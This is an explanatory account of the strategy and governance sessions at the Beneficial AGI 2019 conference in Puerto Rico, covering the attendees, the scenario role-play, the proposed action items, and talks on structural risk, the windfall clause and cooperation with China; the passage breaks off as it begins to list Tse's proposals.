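# The strategy and governance sessions of the Beneficial AGI 2019 conference

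## Why the meeting was called and who attended

Beneficial AGI 2019 was a meeting of AI researchers, policy specialists, philosophers and funders in Puerto Rico, from 2 to 7 January 2019. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that works to reduce extreme risks from new technology, organised it. The meeting was about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. Most of the programme dealt with what such systems should be for and how to make them safe. A smaller part, on strategy and governance, dealt with how AGI developers should behave, what companies and countries might agree on, and whether developers could avoid an AGI race, a competition to build AGI first in which rivals may cut safety work to save time.

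AI governance means the norms, policies, institutions and laws by which people make decisions about AI and carry them out. The Oxford political scientist Allan Dafoe defined it similarly in his conference slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance* (2019), and added a normative sense, in which good governance is usually effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. Governance researchers share the aim of AI safety researchers, but they work on the institutions around the people who build and use AI rather than the technical question of how to build it.

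### The two earlier meetings

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was founded in 2014. Its co-founders include the physicist Anthony Aguirre, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the DeepMind safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, and its president in 2019 was the physicist Max Tegmark. FLI held its first large meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. According to FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the sessions covered economics, law and ethics, the creation of human-level AI, and the "intelligence explosion", the idea that an AI able to improve itself might quickly become far more capable than people.

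An open letter followed within days. More than 70 researchers had signed it by 11 January 2015, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), dated that day. The count on the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) later passed 11,000. The signatories asked for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial as well as capable. The letter does not mention AGI by name, or competition between the people building it.

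The second meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced a list of 23 principles. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the drafting. The organisers condensed a long list of published views and revised it after surveying attendees in advance. Small groups then reworked the list at the meeting, sometimes writing several competing versions of one principle. FLI kept only the wordings that at least 90% of participants supported in a final survey. Even so, some signatories had doubts about the attention to very advanced AI. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with a principle against assuming upper limits on AI's abilities, but worried that it suggested superhuman AI was imminent and so distracted from job losses and terrorism.

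FLI looked further ahead for its third meeting. Gronlund (2019) explained in *Beneficial AGI 2019* that many groups had formed since 2015 to keep present and near-future AI safe, so FLI now wanted to focus on AGI and ask what good future it might help create as well as what risks it posed. The emphasis changed more than the subject, since the 2015 programme had already given two of its four main sessions to human-level AI and what might come after it. In 2019 the organisers took AGI as the premise of the whole programme, which left room to ask who would build it and under what rules.

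### What people had written on governing AGI

Little had been written about AI governance before the meeting. Allan Dafoe directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and in his *GovAI Annual Report 2018* he described the field as in its infancy. He had some incentive to say so, since GovAI depended on grants, including from FLI, but the publication dates support him. Three documents from 2018 mattered most for the Puerto Rico sessions.

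The first is a promise in the Charter of OpenAI, then a young laboratory with the stated goal of building AGI. Press coverage such as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) dates the Charter to April 2018. The Charter defines AGI in more economic terms than usual, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

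OpenAI's written promise to stop competing with a value-aligned rival was unusual for a company, and it had obvious gaps. OpenAI named nobody to judge whether a rival was value-aligned or to estimate the rival's chances of success, and no other developer had to make the same promise. In the same Charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, which a company in a race would also believe. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), did not repeat the promise, though he expected periods of collaboration with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

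GovAI contributed a list of questions, which Dafoe (2018) sorted into three clusters in *AI Governance*: the technical landscape (what AI can do and how fast it might advance), AI politics (how firms, governments and publics interact), and ideal governance (what arrangements people would choose if they could). He asked readers to imagine that, in a year's time, a leading laboratory concludes that a big push would give it superhuman abilities in strategic areas within 6 to 24 months. He wanted to have worked out beforehand what the laboratory, its rivals and governments should do.

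Dafoe worried about races because safety measures plausibly take time and resources, so a developer who fears losing has a reason to skimp on them, which raises the risk of building powerful systems with the wrong goals. He listed three other routes to catastrophe: entrenched totalitarianism, war between great powers, and a slow erosion of values as each competitor gives up what it cares about to keep pace. All four are externalities, harms that fall largely on people other than those who cause them, so Dafoe saw institutions as the remedy. He called the right institutions plausibly close to necessary and sufficient for dealing with these risks. That is a strong claim to rest on a research agenda, and it assumes that the technical problems of safety can be solved given enough time.

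The third document, *Artificial General Intelligence* by Duettmann, Afanasjeva and colleagues, reported on another workshop, where the Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit, had gathered 51 people in 2018 to discuss coordination between great powers. It described an AGI race as one in which the competitors expect a strategic advantage from being first to develop and deploy AGI. Its authors thought such a race would be harder to manage than the nuclear arms race or the space race. Unlike a nuclear attack, AGI could be profitable. Only states could afford bombs or early rockets, while AI was getting cheaper and its developers published freely. Satellites can spot enrichment plants and launch sites, but a dangerous AI project might look like any other AI project.

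The middle part of that comparison no longer holds up well. In 2026 Altman wrote of buying "huge amounts of compute" and building data centres all around the world. Small actors can hardly do that, and buildings of that size are easier to find than a few researchers with rented machines. The field was more scattered in 2018. Duettmann and colleagues cited a survey by Seth Baum, a risk analyst who also came to Puerto Rico. It found 45 AGI projects in 2017, just over half of them in the United States and most in universities or companies. Few had military ties, and many shared staff or worked together, so Baum judged the field relatively cooperative.

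Duettmann and colleagues recommended cooperating first on concrete, low-stakes matters, so that habits and channels for working together would exist when the stakes rose. They also discussed a proposal for a "Benevolent AGI Treaty" under the United Nations, with a task force to monitor research and enforce safety rules. They acknowledged that such bodies' resolutions have little force when members lack incentives to obey them.

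### The timetable

FLI split the event into two parts, which Gronlund described as a two-day technical workshop and a two-and-a-half-day conference for people from a broader AI background.

| Date | Part | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| Wed 2 January, evening | Workshop | Reception |
| Thu 3 January | Workshop | Long-term goals for AGI (morning); technical safety (late afternoon) |
| Fri 4 January, daytime | Workshop | Strategy session (morning); panels on action items (late afternoon) |
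| Fri 4 January, evening | Conference | Reception and posters |
| Sat 5 January | Conference | Overview talks, three of them on strategy; panels on long-term goals |
| Sun 6 January | Conference | Technical safety (morning); strategy and governance (late afternoon) |
| Mon 7 January, morning | Conference | Discussion, a governance panel, a vote on action items |

The first part of the conference, misleadingly called the "technical workshop", included four hours of strategy and governance sessions out of about eleven scheduled hours. On Friday morning, Aguirre chaired a three-hour strategy session in which participants worked through imagined futures. The last hour of the afternoon had two panels, one on the institutions and organisations that AGI would require and one on standards, laws and agreements. There was no separate policy workshop with its own participants. The people who discussed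 laws on Friday had mostly listened to talks on AI safety methods the day before, if they followed the common programme, and some had given those talks. Amanda Askell of OpenAI, for instance, worked on policy and spoke on a technical method for supervising AI.

### Who came

The Future of Life Institute's *Beneficial AGI Participants* (2019) contains 135 short biographies. It does not separate workshop participants from conference participants, so how many people attended any one session is unknown. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER at the Beneficial AGI 2019 Conference* (2019) lists eleven staff, affiliates and advisers of that Cambridge institute who took part, and all eleven are in FLI's file.

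DeepMind, Google's London AI laboratory, had by far the largest company contingent, with 14 staff and an intern. OpenAI had six staff and two advisers, Tencent had three staff, Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had two, and IBM had one. Excluding the intern and advisers, these 26 employees made up about a fifth of the total. Several worked on ethics, policy or strategy, including Miles Brundage at OpenAI and Teddy Collins at DeepMind. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017) lists Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman and Elon Musk as attending Asilomar, but none of the three is in the 2019 file. DeepMind and OpenAI, the companies that mattered most for an AGI race, therefore sent many people who understood the problem but few, if any, who could have committed their employer to a deal.

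About a third of the participants were professors, researchers or students at universities, and most of those worked in computer science. Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal were the best known. Far fewer studied law or politics. Gillian Hadfield of Toronto worked on the design of legal systems, and Martina Kunz of Cambridge was finishing a doctorate on environmental treaties.

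Many of the other attendees came from specialised institutes. Eight were staff or affiliates of FHI, including GovAI, and four were from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on the theory of AI safety. Ten were FLI's own founders and staff. These categories overlap heavily. Tallinn had co-founded both FLI and the Cambridge centre, gave money to similar groups, and had been an investor in and director of DeepMind. Of the 51 people at the Foresight meeting, 16 were also in Puerto Rico, and Dafoe thanks at least 13 people listed in FLI's file in his agenda.

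Funding also connected the group. Holden Karnofsky came from the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded OpenAI, FHI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Bengio's institute and Russell's centre. Other funders listed include the investor Alexander Tamas, Natalie Cargill of the donor network Effective Giving, and two people from the Templeton World Charity Foundation. People who share friends, funders and reading lists will agree more easily than strangers, so their agreement is weaker evidence that governments or rival companies would accept the same ideas.

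A handful of participants had worked in or advised governments. Jason Matheny had directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, and sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up in 2018. Brad Carson had been a congressman, general counsel and under secretary of the US Army, and acting under secretary of defense. Jared Brown advised members of Congress at the Congressional Research Service while working with FLI. Cyrus Hodes was advising the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI, and Charlotte Stix had worked on AI at the European Commission. The file lists no serving minister, legislator or diplomat.

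China was better represented than at Asilomar, where the only panellist Conn listed from a Chinese company was Andrew Ng of Baidu. Eight people in the 2019 file worked for organisations in mainland China or ran an office there:

- Jason Si, Sam Cai and Jeff Cao of Tencent, the internet company, all from its research institute and all specialists in law or policy
- Tiejun Huang, who chaired the computer science department at Peking University
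- Hang Su of Tsinghua University
- Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Xiaohu Zhu of University AI, a teaching company
- Bing Song, who ran the Beijing centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank

De Kai held an academic chair in Hong Kong, and Brian Tse, a GovAI affiliate, had written the Chinese version of the OpenAI Charter. Their attendance was enough for a real exchange between scholars, but no attendee on record held a post in the Chinese government. Tencent sent lawyers and policy researchers, while DeepMind sent people who train models.

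The attendee biographies list nobody from Facebook, Microsoft, Amazon, Apple or Baidu, and nobody from a United Nations body or human-rights organisation. In 2017, one policy panel had included people from the American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch and a UN crime and justice institute. The biographies also list nobody who worked in Africa or Latin America. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose the guests, and *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) describes FLI's conferences as invite-only. There is no record of which absentees declined an invitation and which were never invited.

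### What the confidentiality rule left on record

FLI ran the meeting under what it called a "FrieNDA", a pun on "friend" and NDA (non-disclosure agreement), and posted slides and videos only with the speaker's approval. It had used the same word at Asilomar, and in 2015 it had kept out the media and promised not to share anyone's statements without permission. The rule's purpose is sensible, because a DeepMind employee can speculate more freely about a race with OpenAI if the remark will not appear in a newspaper. But the rule also makes it harder to find out later what people argued and who disagreed.

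FLI posted slides from seven workshop talks but no video. Six of the talks are on technical subjects, and only the one by Shahar Avin, a Cambridge researcher who introduced the scenarios, is from the strategy session. The main record of what the groups did afterwards is the summary that Jessica Cussins of FLI presented to the conference the next day. For the conference itself, FLI posted slides and videos of four talks on strategy and governance, and videos of three panels. But its page does not link to a recording of Aguirre's talk on how AGI might emerge or of the four-way debate that followed, and it does not give the result of the Monday morning vote in which everyone ranked the action items.

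## The strategy session of 4 January: scenarios, role-play and ten proposals

Anthony Aguirre, the chair, probably opened the session at nine o'clock on Friday. Gronlund scheduled ten minutes for a "framing of strategy challenge" without naming a speaker, and no notes from it are public. Shahar Avin then had half an hour to talk about exploring AGI scenarios. Gronlund listed him under Oxford's FHI, but he worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). He had a doctorate in the philosophy of science and had spent a year at Google as a software engineer.

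### What should Bob do?

Avin's slides, online as the Future of Life Institute's *AGI strategy*, begin with a man called Bob, who heads an AGI research laboratory. Avin asked what Bob should do but gave no answer in the slides. Most of the rest is a list of what Bob would need to know before choosing.

He started with four stories that people tell about AGI: technological utopia, an arms race, malicious use and existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future). Each story suggests different advice, so someone who thinks mainly about malicious use will tell Bob to guard his code, while someone who expects utopia may tell him to hurry. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, a survey first published in 2019, Avin (2024) borrowed the biologist Drew Endy's phrase "the half pipe of doom" for the habit of attending only to the extremes, and wanted more work on the large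 space in between.

Avin went through several ways to explore that space in the slides before arriving at role-play, and he set out their strengths and weaknesses in the survey. Single experts often argue well, but their predictions tend to be poor. Workshops bring in more disciplines but risk groupthink. Opinion surveys record what people believe but not why. Trends in data are hard to extend when progress is uneven. Video games let a player try out alternatives. In *Universal Paperclips*, for example, the player acts out a thought experiment about a very intelligent machine with a foolish goal. But video games hardly let people plan a future together, and Avin was drawn to role-play mainly because it does. He also warned that role-play depends heavily on the expertise in the room and on the skill of the facilitator who runs the game.

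Avin sorted the things that might affect Bob's decision into three groups.

| Group | Factors in Avin's slides |
|---|---|
| Development | Inputs; the nature of the problem; control, incentives and openness; safety and security |
| Deployment | Inputs and outputs, control, and safety and security again; also generality, capability and domains of application |
| Landscape | Number and identity of actors; relationships between them; international relations; society and culture; the economy; the environment; security |

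The slides have only these headings. "Inputs" presumably means data, computing power and skilled people. "Security" appears in both the first and last rows, probably because Bob has to worry about both thieves in his own building and armies.

An invented example, not taken from the session, shows how Bob's best choice can depend on both a development factor (how long safety tests take) and a landscape factor (the relationship between the laboratories). Suppose Bob's system is nearly ready, and releasing it carries a 20% chance of disaster without thorough safety tests and a 2% chance after them. A rival is six months behind and will release its own system untested as soon as it can, and whoever releases first settles the outcome. If the tests take a month, Bob can run them and still be first, so the risk is 2%. If the tests take a year, waiting achieves nothing, because the rival will release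 after six months and the risk will be 20% anyway. But if the two laboratories can also inspect each other's work, Bob can offer to wait on condition that the rival does too, and the risk falls back to 2% even though the tests take a year.

Avin next moderated a half-hour panel on which "scenario ingredients" were most likely, and why. Its members knew about different parts of his list:

- Jade Leung, head of research and partnerships at GovAI, studied how relations between companies, governments and researchers lead to cooperation or conflict.
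- Danny Hernandez measured and forecast AI progress at OpenAI.
- Gillian Hadfield, the Toronto law professor, also advised OpenAI on policy.
- Malo Bourgon was chief operating officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-chaired a committee on AGI safety at the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards.

Unfortunately, there is no public record of what they thought likely. A January 2019 forecast by someone in Hernandez's job would be worth checking now.

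### An hour of role-play

At 10:20 the participants split into groups for an hour of scenarios. At least some of the groups presumably acted out parts, since role-play was the last item in Avin's slides and Cussins reported the results under the heading "Role Play" in *Strategy Workshop Summary*. No scenario texts, list of roles, number of players or final outcomes from that hour appear to be public.

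*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019), a paper from the end of that year, is the best guide to Avin's method at the time. It does not mention Puerto Rico, and the session there may have differed. According to the paper, the games were unstructured for the project's first two years. Players could choose roles such as a president, a general, a technology executive or a campaigner, and could attempt anything they had time for. They negotiated, chose secret and public actions, and then heard from the facilitator how the world had changed. Each turn covered a year or two, and a game usually had four to eight turns. To keep players realistic but not timid, the paper suggested that about one action in ten should be something the player thought only 10% likely to happen in reality.

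In one such game in Cambridge, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. By 2035 unemployment in their world was 17.1%, but most people were content because of a universal basic income and other social services. The press reported that someone had built AGI, and its sources were between 25% and 75% confident that it was safe. China was preparing to found a small city on Mars.

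Cussins listed two frustrations from the Puerto Rico role-play. People felt they lacked tools, even in positions "of seemingly great power", and poor coordination between sectors, or even within one group, made it harder to act decisively. She also listed two opportunities. Players gained agency when they set up channels for monitoring and communication, and global players had reasons to cooperate, to enjoy the technology's benefits and to prevent catastrophes.

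The first frustration could reflect a real limit on power, since the head of a leading laboratory cannot stop a rival by giving orders. It could also come from the exercise itself. Avin and colleagues noticed in later games that many players had some idea of what an American president can do but little idea of the powers of a technology executive or the head of an AI laboratory. A player who does not know the powers of the job will feel powerless in it, particularly with only an hour to learn. The participants in Puerto Rico were better informed than most, though few of them had ever run a large company or a government department.

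The point about monitoring and communication is easier to believe, because Bob's offer to wait in the example above is useless unless he can find out whether the rival is waiting too. Cussins did not describe the channels that players set up or say how many groups tried them.

### The later games and their value as evidence

Avin's interest in role-play went back to 2017. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, he got the idea on a visit to FHI, where he joined a three-person game about the future of AI "which did not end well". In March 2019, two months after Puerto Rico, the charitable Long-Term Future Fund gave him $40,000 for a research assistant and other expenses, to scale up the role-play and help new researchers into the field. The fund's *April 2019* (2019) attributes the grant to his earlier work and recommendations from trusted people, and does not mention the session. In the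 same round, the fund gave Aguirre $70,000 for Metaculus, a forecasting website he had co-founded and Avin had included in his slides.

By the end of 2019 Avin and colleagues had run more than 30 events, with between 3 and 70 participants, and had begun to build a more structured game for eight players. Two players each represented the Chinese government, the American government, Tencent and Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind. Each organisation had a limited supply of AI "talent" to spend on a fixed tree of technologies. Dice rolls determined whether the research worked, and a score called "world chaos" tracked global instability. The game became Intelligence Rising, which a charity has overseen since 2022. None of this structure existed in January 2019, so the Puerto Rico session did not use these rules.

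Avin and colleagues reported two preliminary patterns from the first structured games. Cooperation on safety, with some limits on destabilising uses of AI, helped everyone and was often necessary for a good outcome. Players cooperated more easily when they started early or saw a common threat, such as a major accident. Yet in almost every game they put all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even when earlier advances had proved dangerous.

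The larger set of games supports the same conclusion. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) drew on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. It concluded that races were destabilising and that international cooperation was crucial to reducing catastrophic risks. The facilitators had seen no team delay deployment because of imminent safety concerns.

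There is some evidence that role-play improves forecasts. Avin and colleagues cited work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong on predicting decisions in conflicts. Experts and novices both predicted badly when they only imagined themselves in another person's place. When people took the roles and interacted with each other, their decisions matched the real ones much more often. The researchers could measure this because they knew how the conflicts had ended, but nobody can yet check a game about AGI in that way.

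The main objection is that the assumptions of the players and the facilitator shape the results. Avin and colleagues admitted that outcomes in the unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". They tried to correct for this by keeping up with research and by asking players after each game where they disagreed with a ruling. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also discussed bias among facilitators and players. A fixed set of rules makes games more consistent, but the rules then contain the designers' assumptions. It is not very surprising that players raced, because the designers made talent scarce partly to create competition and assumed fast technical progress partly to make the game more dramatic. They also limited the roles to powerful people and left out the people whom the players' decisions would affect.

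The finding that cooperation leads to good endings is weak evidence, because a facilitator or a rulebook decides which endings follow from which actions. The finding that no team held back a deployment is more interesting, because the players made that choice themselves. But recklessness has no real consequences in a game, and the players had only a few hours. Role-play is probably most useful for showing people options and obstacles they had not thought of, which is roughly how Cussins used it.

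The Puerto Rico session is even weaker evidence, because it was one short exercise and the only account of it is a few lines on a slide. CSER says an Intelligence Rising session usually lasts about four hours. Gruetzemacher told Axios in *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that his team had spent a lot of time trying to make a shorter version and that "it just doesn't work". His game was more complicated, but the Puerto Rico groups are unlikely to have explored any future in much depth in an hour.

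### From the scenarios to the action items

The groups reported back from 11:20 until noon, and the organisers then assigned people to the afternoon's panels on action items. Cussins recorded three questions, but no answers, from a discussion of how the scenario variables connect. Who are the relevant actors, and will they still be relevant later? Do current institutions and processes work for people? Could policies for today's AI connect with the policies that AGI will need?

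The two governance panels lasted half an hour each. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute moderated the first, in which Jaan Tallinn, Tanya Singh of FHI and Alex Zhu of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute discussed institutions, platforms and organisations. Allan Dafoe moderated the second, in which Cussins, Hadfield and Teddy Collins of DeepMind discussed standards, laws, regulations and agreements. It finished at six, and Cussins then had less than a day to condense all the proposals, including her own panel's.

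She numbered the ten action items in her summary but did not explain or group them. The groups and plain wording below are therefore an interpretation, with her numbers in brackets.

| What it would change | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Laboratory conduct | Anonymous markets for whistleblowing (2); ways for AI organisations to show credibly that others can trust them (4); a single framework of social responsibility for AI, with progress that people can track (5); better documentation of how machine-learning models perform and what effects they have (9) |
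| Regulation | A new system that uses private regulators (7); early successes in AI policy that would carry over to more advanced systems (8) |
| International policy | Building on what AI policies around the world already have in common (10) |
| Public discussion | Conferences aimed at particular groups or problems (1); new stories about AI in the media (3) |
| Research tools | Help with using machine learning in the social sciences and in civic technology, meaning software for citizens and public services (6) |

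An employee who reveals that a laboratory has skipped its safety tests may lose their job. The proposed whistleblowing market might address this in two ways, and Cussins did not specify which she meant. It might pay for such information anonymously, or it might let insiders bet on questions such as whether the laboratory will have a serious accident within a year. Outsiders could then treat a sudden change in the odds as a warning. But payment would attract false reports as well as true ones, and someone able to cause an accident could profit by betting on it. In a small team, the employer could also probably guess who had talked.

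Private regulators are non-governmental bodies that regulate companies under a government's licence and oversight. They might hire specialists and revise technical rules faster than a ministry could. But if companies can choose and pay their regulator, regulators have a reason to compete by being lenient, so the scheme works only if the government is willing to take licences away. Cussins did not attach names to the proposals, but Hadfield may well have brought this one to the meeting, since her research covered markets for law and she sat on the panel about regulation.

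Item 4, on trust, comes closest to Bob's problem. If he announces that he will test his system thoroughly, his rival learns little, because a careless laboratory would announce the same thing. Letting the rival's engineers watch the tests would be more convincing, because a careless laboratory would find that hard to fake. Item 8, on early policy successes, resembles the Foresight Institute's advice to start with low-stakes cooperation. For instance, a duty to report accidents with today's systems might create an office that already has experience when more dangerous systems arrive.

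All four proposals about laboratory conduct would help outsiders learn what developers are doing, which fits the role-play's lesson about monitoring. The list is otherwise cautious, with no limit on AGI development, no treaty, and nothing like the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing. Most of the items would also make sense for ordinary AI, and none has a responsible organisation, a budget or a deadline. Cussins's slide links to an online list labelled "AI-tools", which may have included such details. The label suggests that participants were collecting the tools players had felt they lacked. No copy of the list seems to exist elsewhere, and it is unclear whether the link still works.

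Cussins closed with three themes. She called for a diverse group of people to do the critical work, and advised the audience to find and concentrate on the opportunities particular to them. She also said that navigating AGI safely would need "some degree of institutional change", but did not say which institutions would have to change, or how much.

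## The talks and panels of 5 to 7 January on governance, racing and cooperation

Cussins gave her summary on Saturday morning, closing an hour on strategy that also included talks by Allan Dafoe and Brian Tse. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also of CSER, spoke about racing on Sunday afternoon. FLI posted slides for all three talks, so their arguments are much easier to follow than those of the surrounding panels.

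### Why AI is hard to govern

Dafoe had 22 minutes to introduce the field. In his slides, he kept the three clusters of his 2018 agenda (the technical landscape, politics and ideal governance) and added a fourth, policy, which he described as turning long-term goals into near-term actions. He presumably added it because academics could work on the first three for years without giving ministers anything to act on.

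AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, so it changes economic, social and military life at once. Dafoe listed eight properties that make it hard to govern. Its harms and benefits are diffuse, so few people have a strong reason to campaign about any one of them. Responsibility is unclear when one company builds a system and another uses it. AI is highly technical, widely available and useful for both good and harmful purposes. It moves fast, its future is very uncertain, and some achievements are irreversible, since nobody can take back a published discovery. The people building it also compete with each other.

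Dafoe illustrated how uncertainty can lead two careful people to opposite conclusions with the physicist Leo Szilard's memory of a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939. Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance of a nuclear chain reaction, and that the conservative thing was to play down the possibility. Szilard thought the conservative thing was to assume it would happen and take precautions. Dafoe called these positions scientific conservatism and policy conservatism, respectively. Scientists lose credibility when their announcements turn out false, but a government that ignores a 10% chance of a new kind of bomb may lose a war.

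The story makes Szilard look prescient, but he told it long after the chain reaction had worked, and people forget the 10% possibilities that came to nothing. His precautions also included the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that urged President Roosevelt to support chain-reaction research and helped to start the American bomb project. Warning a government about AGI could similarly lead it to start a project to build AGI.

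Dafoe also listed eleven lessons, from work with Waqar Zaidi, on the international control of powerful technology. In the best-known attempt at such control, the United States proposed in 1946 to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority, but the Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Some of the lessons are encouraging. Scientists can be politically powerful and can help states cooperate, and radical proposals are possible. Most of the lessons are not encouraging. People misunderstood each other, secrecy made their judgement worse, and they excused "ugly decisions" as necessary. Secrecy and fear also gave some of them power at home. The last lesson is that cooperation depends on trust, which is hard to reconcile with the lessons about secrecy.

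### Structural risk

Later in the talk, Dafoe used the same eight properties as sources of structural risk, the risk of harm arising from the incentives and circumstances around a technology rather than from a single accident or misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) published the full argument a month later in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. They argued that people who sort risks into accidents and misuse look only at the last step before the harm, such as an engineer's mistake or a criminal's faked video.

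Railways before the First World War are their example of a technology that did harm while working as intended. Interlocking timetables meant armies had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped turn a crisis among mostly defensive governments into a general war. AI might undermine nuclear deterrence in a similar way. If it helped one state find another's hidden missile submarines, the second state might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if neither side used an AI weapon.

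Incentives can also make AI itself more dangerous. Investigators found that an Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit.

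One can tell whether a risk is structural by asking whether it would remain if one person behaved better. Bob, the laboratory head in Avin's talk, faces a structural risk when his safety tests take a year and his rival is six months behind. The rival will release an untested system however careful Bob is.

The categories overlap, though. The Uber crash was an accident as well as a result of competition, and somebody decided to turn off the brake. Blaming the structure can excuse people who had a choice. The idea of structural risk is probably more useful as a reminder to ask about incentives than as a third category of disaster.

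It does change the remedy. Better engineers would not have been enough at Uber, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted regulation and legal liability to change the pressures on companies. Countries have no authority above them to do this, so they would have to agree on what the problem is and where to draw lines, then find ways to monitor each other and punish cheating. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that countries have managed this before, as in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

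### The windfall clause

The only policy Dafoe described in any detail was the windfall clause, a company's advance promise to share profits above a very high threshold with humanity. He suggested a threshold of perhaps a trillion dollars a year. By the end of 2019, he and five colleagues had replaced that figure with a sliding scale in *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), which tied the payments to a company's share of gross world product, the total output of the world economy. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on those between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that.

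Their example is a company that makes $5 trillion in 2060, when world product is $268 trillion:

| Part of the profit | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| Next $2,412 billion | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| Remaining $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total: $5,000 billion | | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under a tenth of its profit. A signatory in 2019, however, would probably never have to pay. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed a 1% chance of such profits by 2060, with the same payment every year afterwards, and discounted future money at about 10% a year. They put the expected cost at $649 million in 2010 dollars, about 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. (A rate of exactly 10% gives a figure closer to $1 billion, so they may have used a slightly higher one.)

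Their legal argument also relies on the clause's low expected cost. Managers of American companies must act in the company's interest, but courts judge a decision by what it looked like at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compared the clause to stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005 that later earned him over $5.3 billion, which would have been absurd pay for a company of that size if anyone had known what the options would be worth.

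The main objection is that governments should tax windfall profits and let elected politicians spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues conceded that taxation might be better overall, and suggested that the clause could release a company if the combined burden of taxes and the clause became too high. They replied that a few companies are easier to persuade than a political majority, and that the clause could send money across borders, which most taxes do not. The second point is stronger, because a tax on an American company pays for things in America, while people everywhere might lose their jobs to its products.

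Companies could also avoid the promise through loopholes or accounting, or simply break it. O'Keefe and colleagues thought careful drafting would help with loopholes but could not solve deliberate breach. This is a serious weakness. A company signs expecting to pay nothing, because it would owe money only after becoming one of the most powerful organisations in the world, and by then the clause might be hard to enforce.

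### Tse's case for cooperation with China

Brian Tse, who had translated OpenAI's Charter into Chinese, started from its warning about a race late in AGI development. Tse (2019) argued in *Towards a global community of shared future in AGI* that three beliefs could support global coordination: AGI is a serious possibility in the coming decades, it carries significant risks, and countries can all gain by cooperating on AI. He mostly quoted people in China to show that they held these beliefs.

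Tiejun Huang, who was at the conference, had guessed that AGI might be 15 to 30 years away. Yao Xing, a vice president of Tencent, said building it was one of the three strategic directions of the company's AI laboratory. Zhou Bowen of the online retailer JD.com listed seven technical challenges to achieving it but gave no timetable. The philosopher Zhao Tingyang feared that AGI could bring an irreversible end to human history. Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher, said that serious researchers "should not touch strong AI", roughly another name for AGI. Tse quoted President Xi Jinping and Vice Premier Liu He, who both said that countries needed to work together on AI.

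The quotations show that prominent people in China could discuss AGI and its dangers in public. They are much weaker evidence of a shared Chinese position, and there may not have been one. Yao wanted to build AGI, while Zhou Zhihua wanted everyone to leave it alone. Tse also chose whom to quote, and he did not count the people who disagreed or had no opinion.

Only Xi and Liu could speak for the state, and neither mentioned AGI in the passages Tse used. Xi offered to cooperate on exchanging technology, sharing data and opening markets, all of which would appeal to a country trying to catch up. A 2018 white paper on AI security, which Tse also quoted, similarly recommended international research partly to make AI more robust and easier to regulate, and partly to follow the latest advances and help move from narrow to general intelligence. The next day Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AGI*, quoted a line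 from China's national AI plan about building the country's "first-mover advantage", a goal a government can have while sincerely wanting to cooperate.

Tse also cited a survey in which AI experts in China gave a median estimate of 28 years until AI exceeds human performance. This is better evidence of a general view than any single quotation, though it concerns timing rather than danger.

Translation makes the evidence even harder to interpret. The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, and Tse included the difference in his list of challenges and opportunities. When Robin Li of Baidu made "safe and controllable" AI his highest principle, he could have meant AI that does not harm its users, AI that hackers cannot break into, or AI that the authorities can control.

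Tse proposed four routes to coordination:

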